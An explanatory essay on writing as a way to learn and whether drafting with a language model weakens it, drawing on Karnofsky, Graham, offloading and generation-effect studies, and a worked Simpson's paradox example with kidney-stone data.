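# Writing to learn, and whether drafting with a language model undermines it

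## Learning by writing, and what a language model can take over

Learning by writing means studying a subject by writing about it and doing the reading that the writing requires. Schools rely on it when they set essays. Many scientists, analysts and bloggers do it by choice, because they find that they understand a question better after writing about it. A language model, an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude that produces text on request, can now do much of that writing for them. Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates for its *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026), and 94% reported using generative AI to help with assessed work. What such writers lose, if anything, depends on which part of the work they hand over and on what they wanted from it.

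### Karnofsky's method

*Learning By Writing* (2022) describes how Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses writing to get from never having heard of a topic to holding detailed opinions on it. He picks a claim that might be true and would matter if it were. He reads a little, usually the one to three most prominent pieces that defend the claim, attack it or review the evidence. Then, long before he feels qualified, he writes down what he thinks and defends it as boldly as he can. He lists the weaknesses in his case, chooses one subquestion, reads about it, and revises the claim or switches sides. He repeats this until he can no longer easily refute his own argument, and only then asks other people to try.

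His worked example is the claim that human life has got steadily better throughout history. After reading parts of two books that defend it, and some of their critics, he wrote a crude paragraph in its favour. He argued that the good data cover only the last few centuries, but that hunter-gatherers were very violent, so the distant past was probably worse. He then criticised the paragraph because all his charts came from books arguing for the claim, he had only skimmed the critics, and he had considered no aspect of hunter-gatherer life except violence. So he wrote the opposite claim, that hunter-gatherers had got important things right and that agriculture had ruined them, and looked for the best evidence for it. He now thinks both versions are wrong. He came to think that violence was high among hunter-gatherers, probably rose after the arrival of agriculture, and fell at some later point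 that nobody can date well.

Karnofsky argues against reading both sides thoroughly before writing, because such reading has no natural end. The question of whether life has got better splits into dozens of smaller ones, one for each measure of wellbeing in each period, and a reader could spend years on any of them. Writing down a claim shows which of them matter. Once he had written that a great many charts show improvement over recent centuries, he could see that checking any single chart would gain him little, and that he should look instead at earlier periods and at charts the books might have left out. He also finds it easier to remember what he learns this way.

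This is one experienced investigator's account, with no comparison group, and Karnofsky acknowledges that the method is not pleasant. After reading, he constantly feels that he knows what he thinks, then finds when he starts writing that he does not. Half the time he ends up agreeing with the conventional wisdom anyway.

### Two claims inside "writing is thinking"

People who recommend writing as a way to learn often say that writing is thinking. This slogan combines two claims. The exposure claim is that writing reveals what the writer does not understand, and the memory claim is that writing helps the writer retain what they do understand. The online essay *Write to Think* combines the two openly with a pun, saying that writing "fixes" ideas, both repairing them and setting them in place.

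In an essay, the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2022) argues that writing exposes flaws in ideas that seemed complete. An unwritten idea can feel complete because nothing has forced it to be definite. Writing a sentence commits the writer to one version. Graham then rereads the sentence as a stranger who knows only what is on the page, and usually finds something missing or false. He estimates that half the ideas in an essay come to him while he is writing it.

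Psychologists have tested a related claim. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them and later rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's belief that they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that writing exposes the most gaps when the text has to explain something. The lower ratings do not show that anyone went on to learn how a zipper works. In Karnofsky's method, the writer fills the gaps by reading more.

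Graham goes further than this evidence supports, concluding that someone who never writes has no fully formed ideas about anything nontrivial. That follows only if nothing but writing can fully form ideas, and Graham himself allows that talking also puts ideas into words, though he thinks writing is the stricter test. Tim Requarth's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, in The Transmitter, describes the rival view that the benefit comes from expressing a thought in any external form that somebody can inspect. If so, a lab meeting might work as well as a draft, and perhaps an argument with a language model might too.

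Karnofsky reports better retention from writing and *Write to Think* asserts it, but neither tested it. The closest laboratory finding is the generation effect, in which people remember material they produce themselves better than material they read. Writing may also expose gaps in thinking without improving memory, or the reverse. A writer may find and fix a gap in an argument but forget it within a month, or write out a familiar point, discover nothing, and remember it for years. A language model that asks awkward questions could help a writer find gaps, but the writer probably has to produce the words to get the memory benefit.

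### What writers ask a model to do

Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing*, observed 97 university students writing an essay that combined two opposing texts on predictive modelling in education. The students could consult a language model through the same interface. The requests below, taken from the researchers' coding scheme, illustrate five roles a model can play.

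| What the writer wants | Example of a request | What the writer no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of a source | "What does the assumption mean in text A?" | Some of the close reading |
| A structure | "Create an outline" | Deciding how the points bear on one another |
| Comments on a draft | "Are all main ideas mentioned?" | Some of the search for weaknesses |
| A better sentence | "How can I improve this phrase?" | Finding words for a point already made |
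| A passage | "Write me a 300-word synthesis" | Composing |

Only the last of these, delegating, replaces all of the writer's composing. Rewording replaces a small and often harmless part, but if Graham is right that searching for the correct words is how a writer discovers that an idea was wrong, some of the thinking is lost too. A model's outline contains no finished sentences, but it settles what the argument is, which is the writer's main job in Karnofsky's method. Explanations and comments leave the composing to the writer, though comments take over part of the search for weaknesses, which Karnofsky counts among the hard parts of his process. The blogger Sean Goedecke, who writes in order to learn, is willing to give up that part. In *Blog about things you don't understand yet*, he recommends pasting the finished draft into a model for review, by which point he has already found most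 of the gaps himself. He finds models good at catching real misunderstandings on technical topics, though some of their criticism is plainly wrong.

More British undergraduates use AI to explain concepts than for any other purpose. According to The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*, which breaks down HEPI's figures, 61% have AI explain concepts for their assessed work, 49% have it summarise articles, 39% use it to structure their thoughts, and 25% have it generate text that they edit before submitting. Delegating was more prominent in Poquet and colleagues' laboratory study, where 132 of the 564 requests were for generated text, more than for anything else. The survey counted students who ever use AI in a given way, while the laboratory study counted requests, so the figures measure different things. The laboratory students also had little at stake beyond a 20-euro payment.

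The students used the model in different ways. Seventeen of them asked mainly about the meaning of words and concepts, and wrote 91% of their essays themselves. Another 41 handed over whole chunks of the task with hardly any direction, and still wrote 61%. Twelve students steered the model more actively, telling it how to arrange the essay and what to generate, over an average of 13 requests each. They wrote 24%, the lowest share. Poquet and colleagues see this steering as a sign that the students did some of the comprehension themselves. That may be so, but directing how a text is written is different from writing it, and the researchers did not test what any of the students learned. Their measure of authorship is also rough because it depends on overlapping strings of words, so a student who paraphrased the model closely could count as the author.

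### A better text, more knowledge, more skill

Arguments about drafting with a language model often go wrong because people have different benefits in mind. They may mean a better text, more knowledge of the subject, or more skill at writing, which carries over to other subjects. A biologist who asks a model to polish a grant application may get a much better application without learning anything about biology or writing. A student who struggles alone through an essay may learn the subject well even if the essay is clumsy.

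Requarth distinguishes between how language models affect scientists' output, their writing skill and their understanding. He cites a study in *Science* which found that researchers who adopted language models posted between a third and a half more papers, with the largest gains among those whose first language was not English. This is evidence only about the number of papers. He takes research on automation in aviation and medicine as a warning that scientists who rely on AI for their writing will write worse without it. He found no direct evidence on whether they would also understand their own research less well. He doubts that anyone could run the experiment, since few established scientists would let random assignment decide whether they or an AI wrote their grants for a decade.

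### How researchers measure learning

The quality of a finished essay is not enough to show what its writer learned. In *Learning Versus Performance*, a review of decades of experiments, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour, and performance as what can be observed during practice or immediately after it. Under these definitions, an essay written with a model's help is performance, so researchers measure learning with a test taken without AI, notes or other support.

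Such a test can measure retention and transfer. Retention is remembering the material later, which for Pan and Bjork (2020) means weeks, months or years later, so a quiz ten minutes after the essay is weak evidence of it. Transfer is applying the material to a new case, as when a student who has written about the failure of one bank explains the failure of another.

A fair comparison also needs random assignment, in which chance decides who works with the language model. If students choose for themselves, weaker students may choose the model more often, and their lower scores will then reflect their earlier ability. The students in the predictive-modelling experiment chose how much to use the language model, so even a test at the end could not have cleanly shown the effect of delegating.

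Studies use different tests, so researchers usually compare results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far scores typically lie from their group's average. If one group averages 65 points on an unaided test, another averages 60, and each group has an SD of 10 points, the difference is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5 SD. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, the average member of the better group would score higher than about 69% of the other group. With an SD of 20 points, the same five-point gap would be 0.25 SD.

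### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head, such as a diary or a phone reminder, to reduce the mental work of a task. It often helps a great deal. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports that reminders can cut memory errors in experiments by a factor of ten or more. The drawback appears when people later need what they offloaded.

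Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured how offloading affects memory. Their participants copied arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another, and could see only one window at a time. A randomly chosen half had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to look back at the original. The other half could look back at once, so they did it more often and held less in memory. They finished each arrangement faster (about 49 seconds against 55, excluding the waiting time) and made no more mistakes. But on an unexpected memory test, they put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, against 7.1 for those who had to wait, a difference of about 0.4 SD. In a later experiment, participants who were forced to offload as much as possible, but knew that a test was coming, almost made up the loss. Remembering the positions of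 pictures is very different from understanding an argument, but the finding suggests that intending to learn can offset much of the memory loss from offloading.

Good performance with help is therefore weak evidence of learning, and can even be misleading. In one joystick experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork review, people whose hands were guided by another person did better during training than people who practised unguided, but worse six weeks later. The same happens with texts. Students who read a passage twice recalled more of it after five minutes than students who read it once and then tried to recall it, but less after two days and after a week. Unguided practice and trying to recall a text are examples of what psychologists call desirable difficulties, conditions that make study harder but improve later memory or understanding.

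Not every kind of help harms learning. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate, whereas a language model can take over that decision too. The early evidence on models is mixed. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) reports that students and knowledge workers commonly do worse after losing access to AI than people who never had it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), however, people who had practised with a model scored 62% on an unaided test and people who had practised without one scored 65%, a gap of less than 0.1 SD that chance could easily produce. Participants who also received feedback that drew attention to how they were learning got fewer answers from the model and scored higher without it.

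Requarth used to recommend that writers delegate the tedious parts and keep the useful struggle, but he no longer does. Writers who are stuck may be tired, unable to find the words, or yet to understand the point, and these feel alike from the inside. People misjudge their own learning in simpler tasks too. In an experiment on recognising painters' styles, participants learned far more when the painters were mixed together, yet 78% thought that studying one painter at a time had worked as well or better. Requarth's extension of such findings to writers is an inference, but he adds that he once accepted an adequate paragraph from a model and realised much later that he had never worked out what he thought. His graduate programme has since voted to prohibit AI in thesis proposals and dissertations, knowing that it cannot enforce the rule. He worries most about the passages that writers cannot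 yet write because they do not understand the point, which are also the ones they are most tempted to delegate.

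## One hard passage, written by hand and written by a model

Requarth's worry about the passages that writers cannot yet write is easier to judge by following one such passage from start to finish. Suppose that two writers, Ruth and Daniel, are each working on an article about medical statistics for general readers. Both articles have to explain how a treatment can do better in every subgroup of patients and still do worse overall. The writers know most of their material, but neither understands this point. Ruth will write the passage herself, and Daniel will paste in a paragraph from a language model.

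### The puzzle

Both writers use figures from a real study of kidney stones. Treatment A covered open surgical procedures, and treatment B covered closed ones. The table shows how many patients were treated successfully.

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Treatment B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

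A did better on both small and large stones, yet B did better on all patients together. The arithmetic is correct. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had mentioned similar effects around 1900. It is uncommon enough to surprise people. In a table of this shape filled in at random, the chance of a reversal is 1 in 60.

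An article has to do more than print both results, because a reader with a kidney stone would want to know which treatment to ask for.

### Ruth writes the passage

Ruth has read about the case, and she closes the page before she starts writing. She remembers the reversal and writes that it happens "because the groups differ in size", a phrase she half remembers and that sounds like an explanation. She gets stuck on the next sentence, where she has to tell the reader how a difference in size could put B ahead. Her best guess is that more patients had B, so B had more successes. She looks at the table again and finds that each treatment had 350 patients. A bigger group would not have raised the success rate anyway, because the rate is divided by the number of patients.

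She tries again with the subgroups, which do differ in size. A went to 87 patients with small stones and 263 with large ones, and B went to 270 and 80. But subgroup size alone doesn't explain the result. If ten times as many patients had received B, 2,700 with small stones and 800 with large, and it had worked just as well in each subgroup, its overall success rate would still be 83%. That leaves the proportions, and three-quarters of A's patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of B's.

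She also needs to know that large stones are harder to treat, because the uneven mix would have done no harm if stone size made no difference to success. A's success rate is 20 points lower on large stones than on small ones, and B's is 18 points lower. She can now defend the claim that A did worse overall because doctors gave it the harder cases.

She checks this with some arithmetic. An overall success rate is an average of the subgroup rates, weighted by the share of patients in each subgroup:

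- A: 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73% ≈ 78%
- B: 0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 69% ≈ 83%

Then she gives both treatments the same mix of stones. Of the 700 patients in the study, 357 had small stones, which is 51%. With that mix the figures become:

- A: 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73% ≈ 83%
- B: 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69% ≈ 78%

The recalculation reverses the order of the two overall rates. The rates differed by only four to six points between treatments but by about 20 between stone sizes, so an uneven mix of stone sizes could easily hide the better treatment. A would have kept its overall lead if about 48% or more of its patients had had small stones, but only 25% did. The recalculation assumes that stone size was the only important difference between the two groups of patients. Ruth cannot tell from the table whether that is true, so she adds a sentence to warn her readers.

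### Daniel asks a model

Daniel gives the table to a model and asks why B wins overall. Suppose he gets this back:

> Treatment A works better for both small and large stones. It looks worse overall because doctors used it mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat, while most of B's patients had small stones.

The paragraph is correct. Daniel checks it against the table, recognises that it is right, changes a word or two and moves on. This takes him two minutes, where Ruth may have spent an hour, and his passage is as good as hers and possibly clearer. Nobody could tell from the two articles which writer had understood the paradox. Daniel has also learned that the reversal comes from an uneven share of hard cases.

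But Daniel has never had to rule anything out. Ruth knows why the size of the groups does not explain the result, because she believed that it did and then noticed the two 350s. If the model had given Daniel a smooth paragraph attributing the result to the size of the groups, he might have accepted that as right too.

### One question for both of them

Ruth and Daniel now face the same question about a changed table, with no notes and no model. Suppose the columns recorded whether a patient caught an infection after the operation, instead of stone size. Every number stays the same, so A still succeeds more often than B both among patients with an infection and among those without one, but less often overall. Suppose too that chance decided who had which treatment, so the two groups of patients were alike to begin with. Should a patient go by the overall success rates or the rates within each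 column?

The overall comparison is the right one, and B is the better treatment. Three-quarters of A's patients caught an infection, against less than a quarter of B's, and since the patients started out alike, A must have caused the difference. Comparing infected patients only with other infected patients leaves out A's main harm. It is also unfair, because B's few infected patients may have been unusually frail people who would have caught an infection after almost any operation.

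Ruth has a good chance of getting this right. Her explanation was that doctors *gave* A the harder cases, so she can ask whether they did so here, and see that this time A made its own cases harder. Daniel remembers that one should compare patients within subgroups, and if he does that here he will choose A. Ruth could still get it wrong, since her finished passage does not deal with the question and she may have concluded that one should always split the data. Daniel may remember that in the model's paragraph the doctors chose the treatment after seeing the stone, and work out the right answer from there. This is a thought experiment, and the claim is only that Ruth is more likely to succeed, because she had to find out what each part of the explanation was for.

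The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the general conditions under which subgroup figures give the effect of a treatment. One is that the treatment must not affect the variable that defines the subgroups. Stone size meets that condition and infection does not, even though the numbers are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the table alone whether the subgroup figures give the treatment's effect.

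Even a writer who had learned Pearl's condition by heart could choose the wrong figures. For the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. Women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates, and after accounting for that, researchers found a small bias in favour of women. A person's sex can influence which department they apply to, so someone who knew only the condition might throw out the departmental figures. But those are the figures to use when asking whether admissions committees favoured men, while the overall figures show how likely women were to get in at all. To choose between them, a writer has to know what is being asked and how the data came about.

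### Why the paragraph feels like understanding

Daniel would probably give himself a high mark if someone asked him to rate his grasp of the paradox from one to seven. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding of things like zippers and can openers this way, and the ratings fell after people wrote out an explanation. A plausible reason is that people judge their understanding by signs that are easy to notice. Someone who has used zippers all his life can recognise one, say what it is for and work it in the dark without knowing what the slider does to the teeth. He finds out that he doesn't know when he has to write that step down.

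A fluent paragraph supplies more of these easy signs. Daniel sees that each sentence is true and follows from the one before. He can agree with a sentence just by finding nothing wrong with it, but to write it he would have had to choose it over others, including some wrong ones that also sounded plausible. *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who contrasts "nodding along while reading something" with producing a text and argues that people easily accept an approximate word once it is on the page.

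Applying the zipper findings to Daniel is still an inference. A reader could also expose their own illusion of explanatory depth by stopping halfway through a well-made paragraph and trying to predict the rest, but nothing pushes Daniel to do that.

The post also shows how many problems a reader can miss in a model's writing. Its author, who knows a good deal about AI chip smuggling, asked Claude for a short paragraph introducing the subject. The paragraph looked reasonable, but on a close reading the author found fault with eight points. For example, Claude had written that chips are easy to smuggle partly because they are compact, but smugglers usually move whole servers, which are bulky, and send them openly under false labels. The lower end of Claude's range of estimates for the number of smuggled chips was also almost certainly wrong. The author admits that someone who knew less would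 have missed most of these problems unless they thought very hard.

The example is a single paragraph, and its critic already opposed this kind of writing and knew where it came from. Many of the complaints are about vagueness, and plenty of human writers are vague. The post limits its claims to current and near-future models, and the argument from errors will weaken as models make fewer of them. Daniel's difficulty doesn't depend on errors, because his paragraph was correct and he still could not have told it from one that was nearly correct.

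The post then claims that its author could not have written the paragraph alone without noticing a point of confusion. That is too strong. Ruth wrote that the groups differed in size and noticed nothing wrong. She caught the mistake because she tried to write the next sentence and then checked a total.

### What one passage is worth

The hard passage might take up only 150 words of a 2,000-word article, or 7.5%, but it held most of the new understanding Daniel could have gained from writing the article, and he handed it over to the model. He understood the other 1,850 words before he began. Writing them out might help him remember them and might turn up a surprise or two.

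The passage also affects the rest of the article. Once Ruth has seen that the result depended on who got which treatment, she can ask whether the same is true of every other study she cites. She may find that two paragraphs she thought were finished now look doubtful. Karnofsky's method works in the same way, since he uses the claims he has written to decide what to read next. Daniel's paragraph is correct, but he has no particular reason to look at the others again.

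All of this assumes that Ruth gets to the right answer, and she may not. She was lucky that the table contained two equal totals. If 500 patients had received B and 350 had received A, the totals would have seemed to confirm her guess, and she might have stopped there. She would then have published a false explanation, and might have believed it more firmly because she had worked it out herself. Daniel would have written the better text and known the subject better. Many hard passages contain no figure that would expose a wrong guess, and a writer working alone on one of those needs a critic, which could be a model.

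She could also give up. After an hour she might cut the passage, or cover the gap with a phrase such as "for complex statistical reasons". She would at least have learned that she did not understand the point, but Daniel would know that hard cases were part of the explanation. Beginners in particular often do better with a worked example than with a problem that is too hard for them, so the value of struggling depends on how close the writer is to the answer.

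Daniel could learn a lot from the model's paragraph by questioning it. He could work out what would happen if both treatments had the same mix of stones. He could put the paragraph away, write his own version from memory and compare the two. He could ask the model when the subgroup figures would mislead, and so learn about the infection case, which Ruth may never think of. There is evidence that people can learn from examples supplied by a model. If Daniel did all this, he would have done much of Ruth's thinking in a different order, and might end up knowing more than she does.

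Writing the hard passage by hand still has an advantage, though a smaller one than its keenest supporters claim. Ruth had to test her explanation at least a little before she could write the next sentence. Daniel had a finished passage from the start, so he could choose whether to test it. Writers who are tired or late are likely to skip the testing, and they are also the most likely to ask a model for the paragraph. How much this matters depends on what the writer wanted. If Daniel only needed a correct explanation for a leaflet and will never think about subgroups again, he has lost very little.

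### A mess on the page

Justis Mills, an editor who gives feedback on drafts for the online forum LessWrong, argues in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (2026) that bad prose can be useful to its writer. Someone who writes about an idea he does not understand well produces a mess, and it remains a mess until he sorts out the idea. Clear prose therefore used to be decent evidence of clear thought. A language model will write clearly about a vague idea, and if a writer asks it to find holes in a muddled argument, it may invent some that he then hedges against. The resulting article has sources and caveats but no considered thought.

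Mills worries mainly that readers will notice machine prose and stop reading. One commenter pointed out that Mills cannot know how often he is fooled, since he never counts the machine prose he takes for human. That is a good objection to his claim about readers, but not to his claim that writers who use a model lose a warning sign, which they do whether or not anyone catches them. Ruth got such a warning when her second sentence did not follow from her first. *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything* quotes the editor Clara Collier on a similar experience, in which she fiddles with a transition that will not work and then realises that the two points do not belong together.

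Mills tested himself, in a small way, while revising the abstract of an academic paper to satisfy its reviewers. Short of time, he had Claude write a new one, which looked good. He was tempted to use it but wrote his own from scratch. While writing it, he saw that Claude had included unnecessary things and stressed things that were not very important. He then showed Claude his version and accepted one of its two objections. He had only skimmed Claude's abstract, so a slow, suspicious reading might have revealed the same faults, and he does not claim to have learned more about the paper's subject.

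Not everyone recognises Mills's description of a mess. One commenter wrote that the more he has thought about a topic, the messier his writing gets, because he has more threads to untangle. A reply in the same discussion said that a muddled idea will usually come out muddled, but a clear idea can too, because writing is hard. On this view, a messy draft is a reason to suspect that the idea is muddled but doesn't prove it, and a writer who goes straight to a model for clarity never considers the possibility. Clear prose proves little either, since people can learn at school to write elegantly about nothing. Ruth's bad explanation was a clear sentence, and the mess appeared only when she tried to build another sentence on it. Łukasz Stafiniak (2026), in a reply written with Claude, *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, does not dispute the failures Mills describes, but thinks they are the wrong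 ones to look at and that one form of writing with a model is worth defending.

### The dispute on LessWrong

On the same forum, Michael Samoilov takes a stricter line than Mills. In his essay *...And Yet, Defend your Thoughts from AI Writing*, he accepts no prose or suggestions for prose from AI in any writing where he is wrestling with an idea. He will use a model as a thesaurus or ask it to assess a draft, and he exempts work emails and translation. He thinks writers who borrow a model's phrasing replace their thought while believing they are changing only how they express it.

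A commenter replied that this would also rule out learning from an editor or an English teacher. When the commenter cannot fix a clumsy sentence, they sometimes ask a model for alternatives. Before models, they would have left the sentence in. This is a fair point against Samoilov, who compares using a model with struggling on alone, because many writers would have given up instead.

The commenter's example came from a piece about why time drags at a bus stop. According to the piece, nobody can wait better or worse, but someone who forgets the clock for three minutes feels that he has made progress. One sentence attributed this feeling to "some of the same machinery" that the brain uses for feedback on other tasks, and the commenter thought the sentence was unclear. Claude agreed that it introduced too much without enough preparation. Claude offered three longer versions and recommended one,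 but the commenter used none of them and eventually deleted the sentence.

Samoilov took this as support for his view, since the commenter had spotted the unclear sentence before asking and had solved the problem by thinking about what the passage was for. He doubted that Claude would ever have suggested a deletion. He also noticed that all three of its versions explained the point with a comparison, and argued that a writer picking the best of three may never see a fault that they share. The commenter answered that asking Claude had started the thinking. The suggestions were so poor that they showed the idea itself was unclear, and explaining it at greater length would have distracted from the piece. Samoilov replied that this works only for people who stay actively sceptical, and that most people turn to a model when they are already worn out.

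The example gives the commenter limited support. Poor suggestions can make a writer think, at least if the writer already has a draft and a doubt about it. Daniel had neither when he asked for his paragraph, and the paragraph he got was good, so nothing in it would have prompted him to think again. Samoilov also offered his own version, in which the brain aims "its reward circuitry even at non-instrumental tasks". It is shorter than the original but may not mean the same thing, because people wait for a bus in order to get somewhere, which makes waiting instrumental. Human editors, like models, can replace a writer's idea with their own, though Samoilov acknowledged that his version depended on what the commenter had meant.

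Much of this argument, including the commenter's best evidence, is about writing skill. Samoilov compares learning from somebody else's rewrites to learning tennis by watching Roger Federer, and mentions that he understands Russian but cannot speak it. At school, the commenter was sure that a summary of about 250 words could not be any shorter. The teacher crossed out the redundant words in a couple of sentences without explanation, and the commenter then cut the whole summary to about 190. Samoilov concedes that examples can teach a writer to spot redundant words, and that his strictness could shut out beginners. He still estimates, without data, that AI prevents 90 to 95% of the improvement open to people who already write online.

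Neither of them addressed whether the commenter learned more about how the brain tracks progress. A writer can easily get better at explaining a subject without understanding it better. Daniel might study the model's paragraph closely, learn how to explain a statistical puzzle in four short sentences, and still tell the patient with the infection figures to choose treatment A.

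## The generation effect, from single words to whole texts

Ruth had to produce her explanation, while Daniel only had to read his. Psychologists have studied a much simpler version of this difference, the generation effect, since the 1970s. Most of the experiments use single words, and some use short texts. Participants rarely have to explain something puzzling, so applying the results to writing takes some care.

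### Words on cards

In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) wanted to check the common belief that people learn better by doing something than by passively taking it in. They narrowed this to whether someone remembers a word better after coming up with it than after reading it, which they could test with index cards.

Some earlier experiments let people make up their own words, which made the comparison with reading unfair. People may pick words that already mean something to them, and they might have remembered those words just as well after reading them. To get both groups to end up with the same words, Slamecka and Graf gave every student a rule, such as "synonym". Students who produced words saw cards like "rapid-f" and nearly always answered "fast". Students who only read saw "rapid-fast". Everyone said both words aloud once.

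In the first experiment, 24 students at the University of Toronto went through 100 cards, each with a pair of words related by one of five rules. Besides synonyms, there were opposites (long-short), members of a category (ruby-diamond), associations (lamp-light) and rhymes (save-cave). Half the students produced the second word and half read it. They then circled the word they had met in each set of three. Those who had produced the words recognised more of them and felt surer of their correct answers. The benefit was about the same for every rule, and it did not matter whether students had four seconds a card or went at their own pace. In a second experiment, 12 students produced half the words and read the other half. Whether they knew that a test was coming made no difference.

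The third experiment bears most directly on the hard passage. Slamecka and Graf tested whether producing a word simply made students pay more attention to the whole card. If so, they should also have remembered the cue better, the word printed in full beside the one they produced. 24 students worked through 66 rhyming pairs, producing the second word in half of them and reading it in the other half. On the test, some had to recognise the second words and others the cues. Producing a word greatly improved recognition of that word but did not improve recognition of the cue.

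The last two experiments tested recall, which is harder than recognition because students have to come up with the word themselves. In one, 12 students studied 60 words and wrote down all they could remember, five times. They recalled more of the words they had produced than of those they had read, though the gap narrowed in the last two rounds as they learned the list. In the other, 24 students saw one word of each rhyming pair and had to supply its partner. Over five rounds, they recalled 68% of the second words they had produced and 61% of those they had read. When they had to recall the first word, or cue, they succeeded 53% of the time if they had produced its partner and 51% if they had read it. The gain was more than three times as large for second words as for cues, but with so few students that difference could have been due to chance. Slamecka and Graf left open whether producing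 a word also helps people recall its cue.

### Writing everything except the hard passage

Suppose a model writes one passage of an article and a person writes the rest. If the experiment with rhymes is a guide, writing the rest will not help the writer remember the model's passage, even if they have to read it closely to write the paragraph that follows. The students had to use each cue to find its rhyme, and they said the cue aloud, but they recognised these cues no better than the ones on cards they had only read.

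The comparison is loose. A student can find a rhyme for "save" without thinking about what the word means. Slamecka and Graf warned that the result might not hold for pairs connected by meaning, as the paragraphs of an article are. They also measured memory for words, so their results don't show whether the writer understands the passage, or whether writing it would have exposed a mistake.

The tasks were also very easy. Students got about 6% of the words wrong in the first experiment and fewer than 1% in the experiments with rhymes. Slamecka and Graf left the wrong answers out of the scoring in the first two experiments. Their evidence therefore concerns words that people can almost always produce, not hard passages that a writer cannot yet produce.

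### How large the effect is

*The generation effect* (Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues, 2007) pooled 445 estimates from 86 studies and found an average benefit of 0.40 SD for producing the material over reading it.

Schindler and Richter (2023) report in *Text Generation Benefits Learning* that the benefit varied widely with the conditions. It was 0.64 SD on tests more than a day later and 0.41 SD on immediate tests, so it seems to last. It was 0.60 SD for lists of up to 25 items but only 0.09 SD for lists of more than 50.

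McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, pooled a larger set of 126 articles. People remembered about 58% of what they had produced and 48% of what they had read. The gap was 16 percentage points when the test came more than a day later, though few experiments waited that long. It shrank to 6 points for lists of more than 50 items, though Slamecka and Graf had found a clear benefit with 100 words. Larger studies tended to find smaller benefits, perhaps because some small studies with disappointing results were never published. After adjusting for this, McCurdy and colleagues estimated the benefit at about 8 points.

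Intending to learn can reduce the advantage of producing material over reading it. When people knew a test was coming, they remembered more of what they read but no more of what they produced, and the benefit of producing fell from about 12 points to 9. The picture-copying experiments on offloading are consistent with this.

Some experiments mix words to produce and words to read in one list, while others use separate lists. According to McCurdy and colleagues, people remembered about 59% of the words they produced in mixed lists and 60% in separate ones. For words they read, the figures were 45% in mixed lists and 49% in separate ones. Producing words therefore had a larger advantage in mixed lists, mostly because people remembered the words they read less well. One explanation is that people give more attention to the words they have to produce. Similarly, someone who writes an article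 but pastes in one passage from a language model may pay least attention to the pasted passage, which needs it most. This is only a possibility, because the differences are small and come from comparing separate groups of experiments on words.

Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) note that the generation effect also appears with trivia questions and mathematical problems. They suggest that learners who notice the benefit in their own recall may then study new material more effectively. A writer who has noticed it might also read the model's passage less passively.

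### Why producing a word helps

Slamecka and Graf could already rule out the simplest explanation, that people remember words they produce because they spend more time on them or repeat them more often. Both groups said each word once, and students who read had more time to rehearse the answer because it was in front of them from the start. McCurdy and colleagues compared seven other explanations with the accumulated results. Four concern the word itself, and three concern details that surround it, such as where it appeared or the colour of its letters.

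| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What McCurdy and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a word takes more effort | Harder tasks bring a larger benefit | 18 points for easy tasks, 17 for hard ones |
| People neglect the words they read in favour of those they produce | No benefit when each person only reads or only produces | The benefit falls from 14 points to 7 but remains |
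| Producing a word draws on its meaning | No benefit for meaningless strings of letters | 13 points for real words, none for invented ones |
| Producing a word strengthens both the memory of it and its links to other words | A benefit on every kind of memory test | 10 to 14 points, depending on the test |
| Producing a word ties it to the details around it | Better memory for those details | 3 points better |
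| Producing a word uses up attention that the details need | Worse memory for those details | 3 points better |
| People think about meaning when they produce a word and notice its appearance when they read it | Better memory for details such as place, worse for details such as colour | 8 points better, 5 points worse |

Harder tasks did not bring a larger memory benefit than easier ones, which weakens the argument that writing helps because it is hard. McCurdy and colleagues think the kind of thinking matters more than the amount. But they had to rely on each experimenter's judgment of which tasks were harder, so their results do not rule out effort completely. Still, the results give a writer no reason to expect much benefit from spending an hour on a passage, apart from what he thinks about during that hour.

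The results on surrounding details slightly qualify the finding of the experiment with rhymes. Generating an item improved memory for surrounding details by 3 points on average, compared with 12 for the item itself. Only details related to meaning or place improved. Composing a passage may therefore also help writers remember the passage next to it, but probably much less than the one they composed.

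Slamecka and Graf offered another explanation that bears on the hard passage. A student who answers "fast" already knows the word and retrieves it from memory, and remembering something once makes it easier to remember again. If so, producing material would help people keep what they partly know already, and would do less for someone who had nothing to retrieve. The results for invented words seem to fit, since people remembered 44% of them whether they produced them or read them. Some researchers have concluded that producing answers is a poor way to learn anything new.

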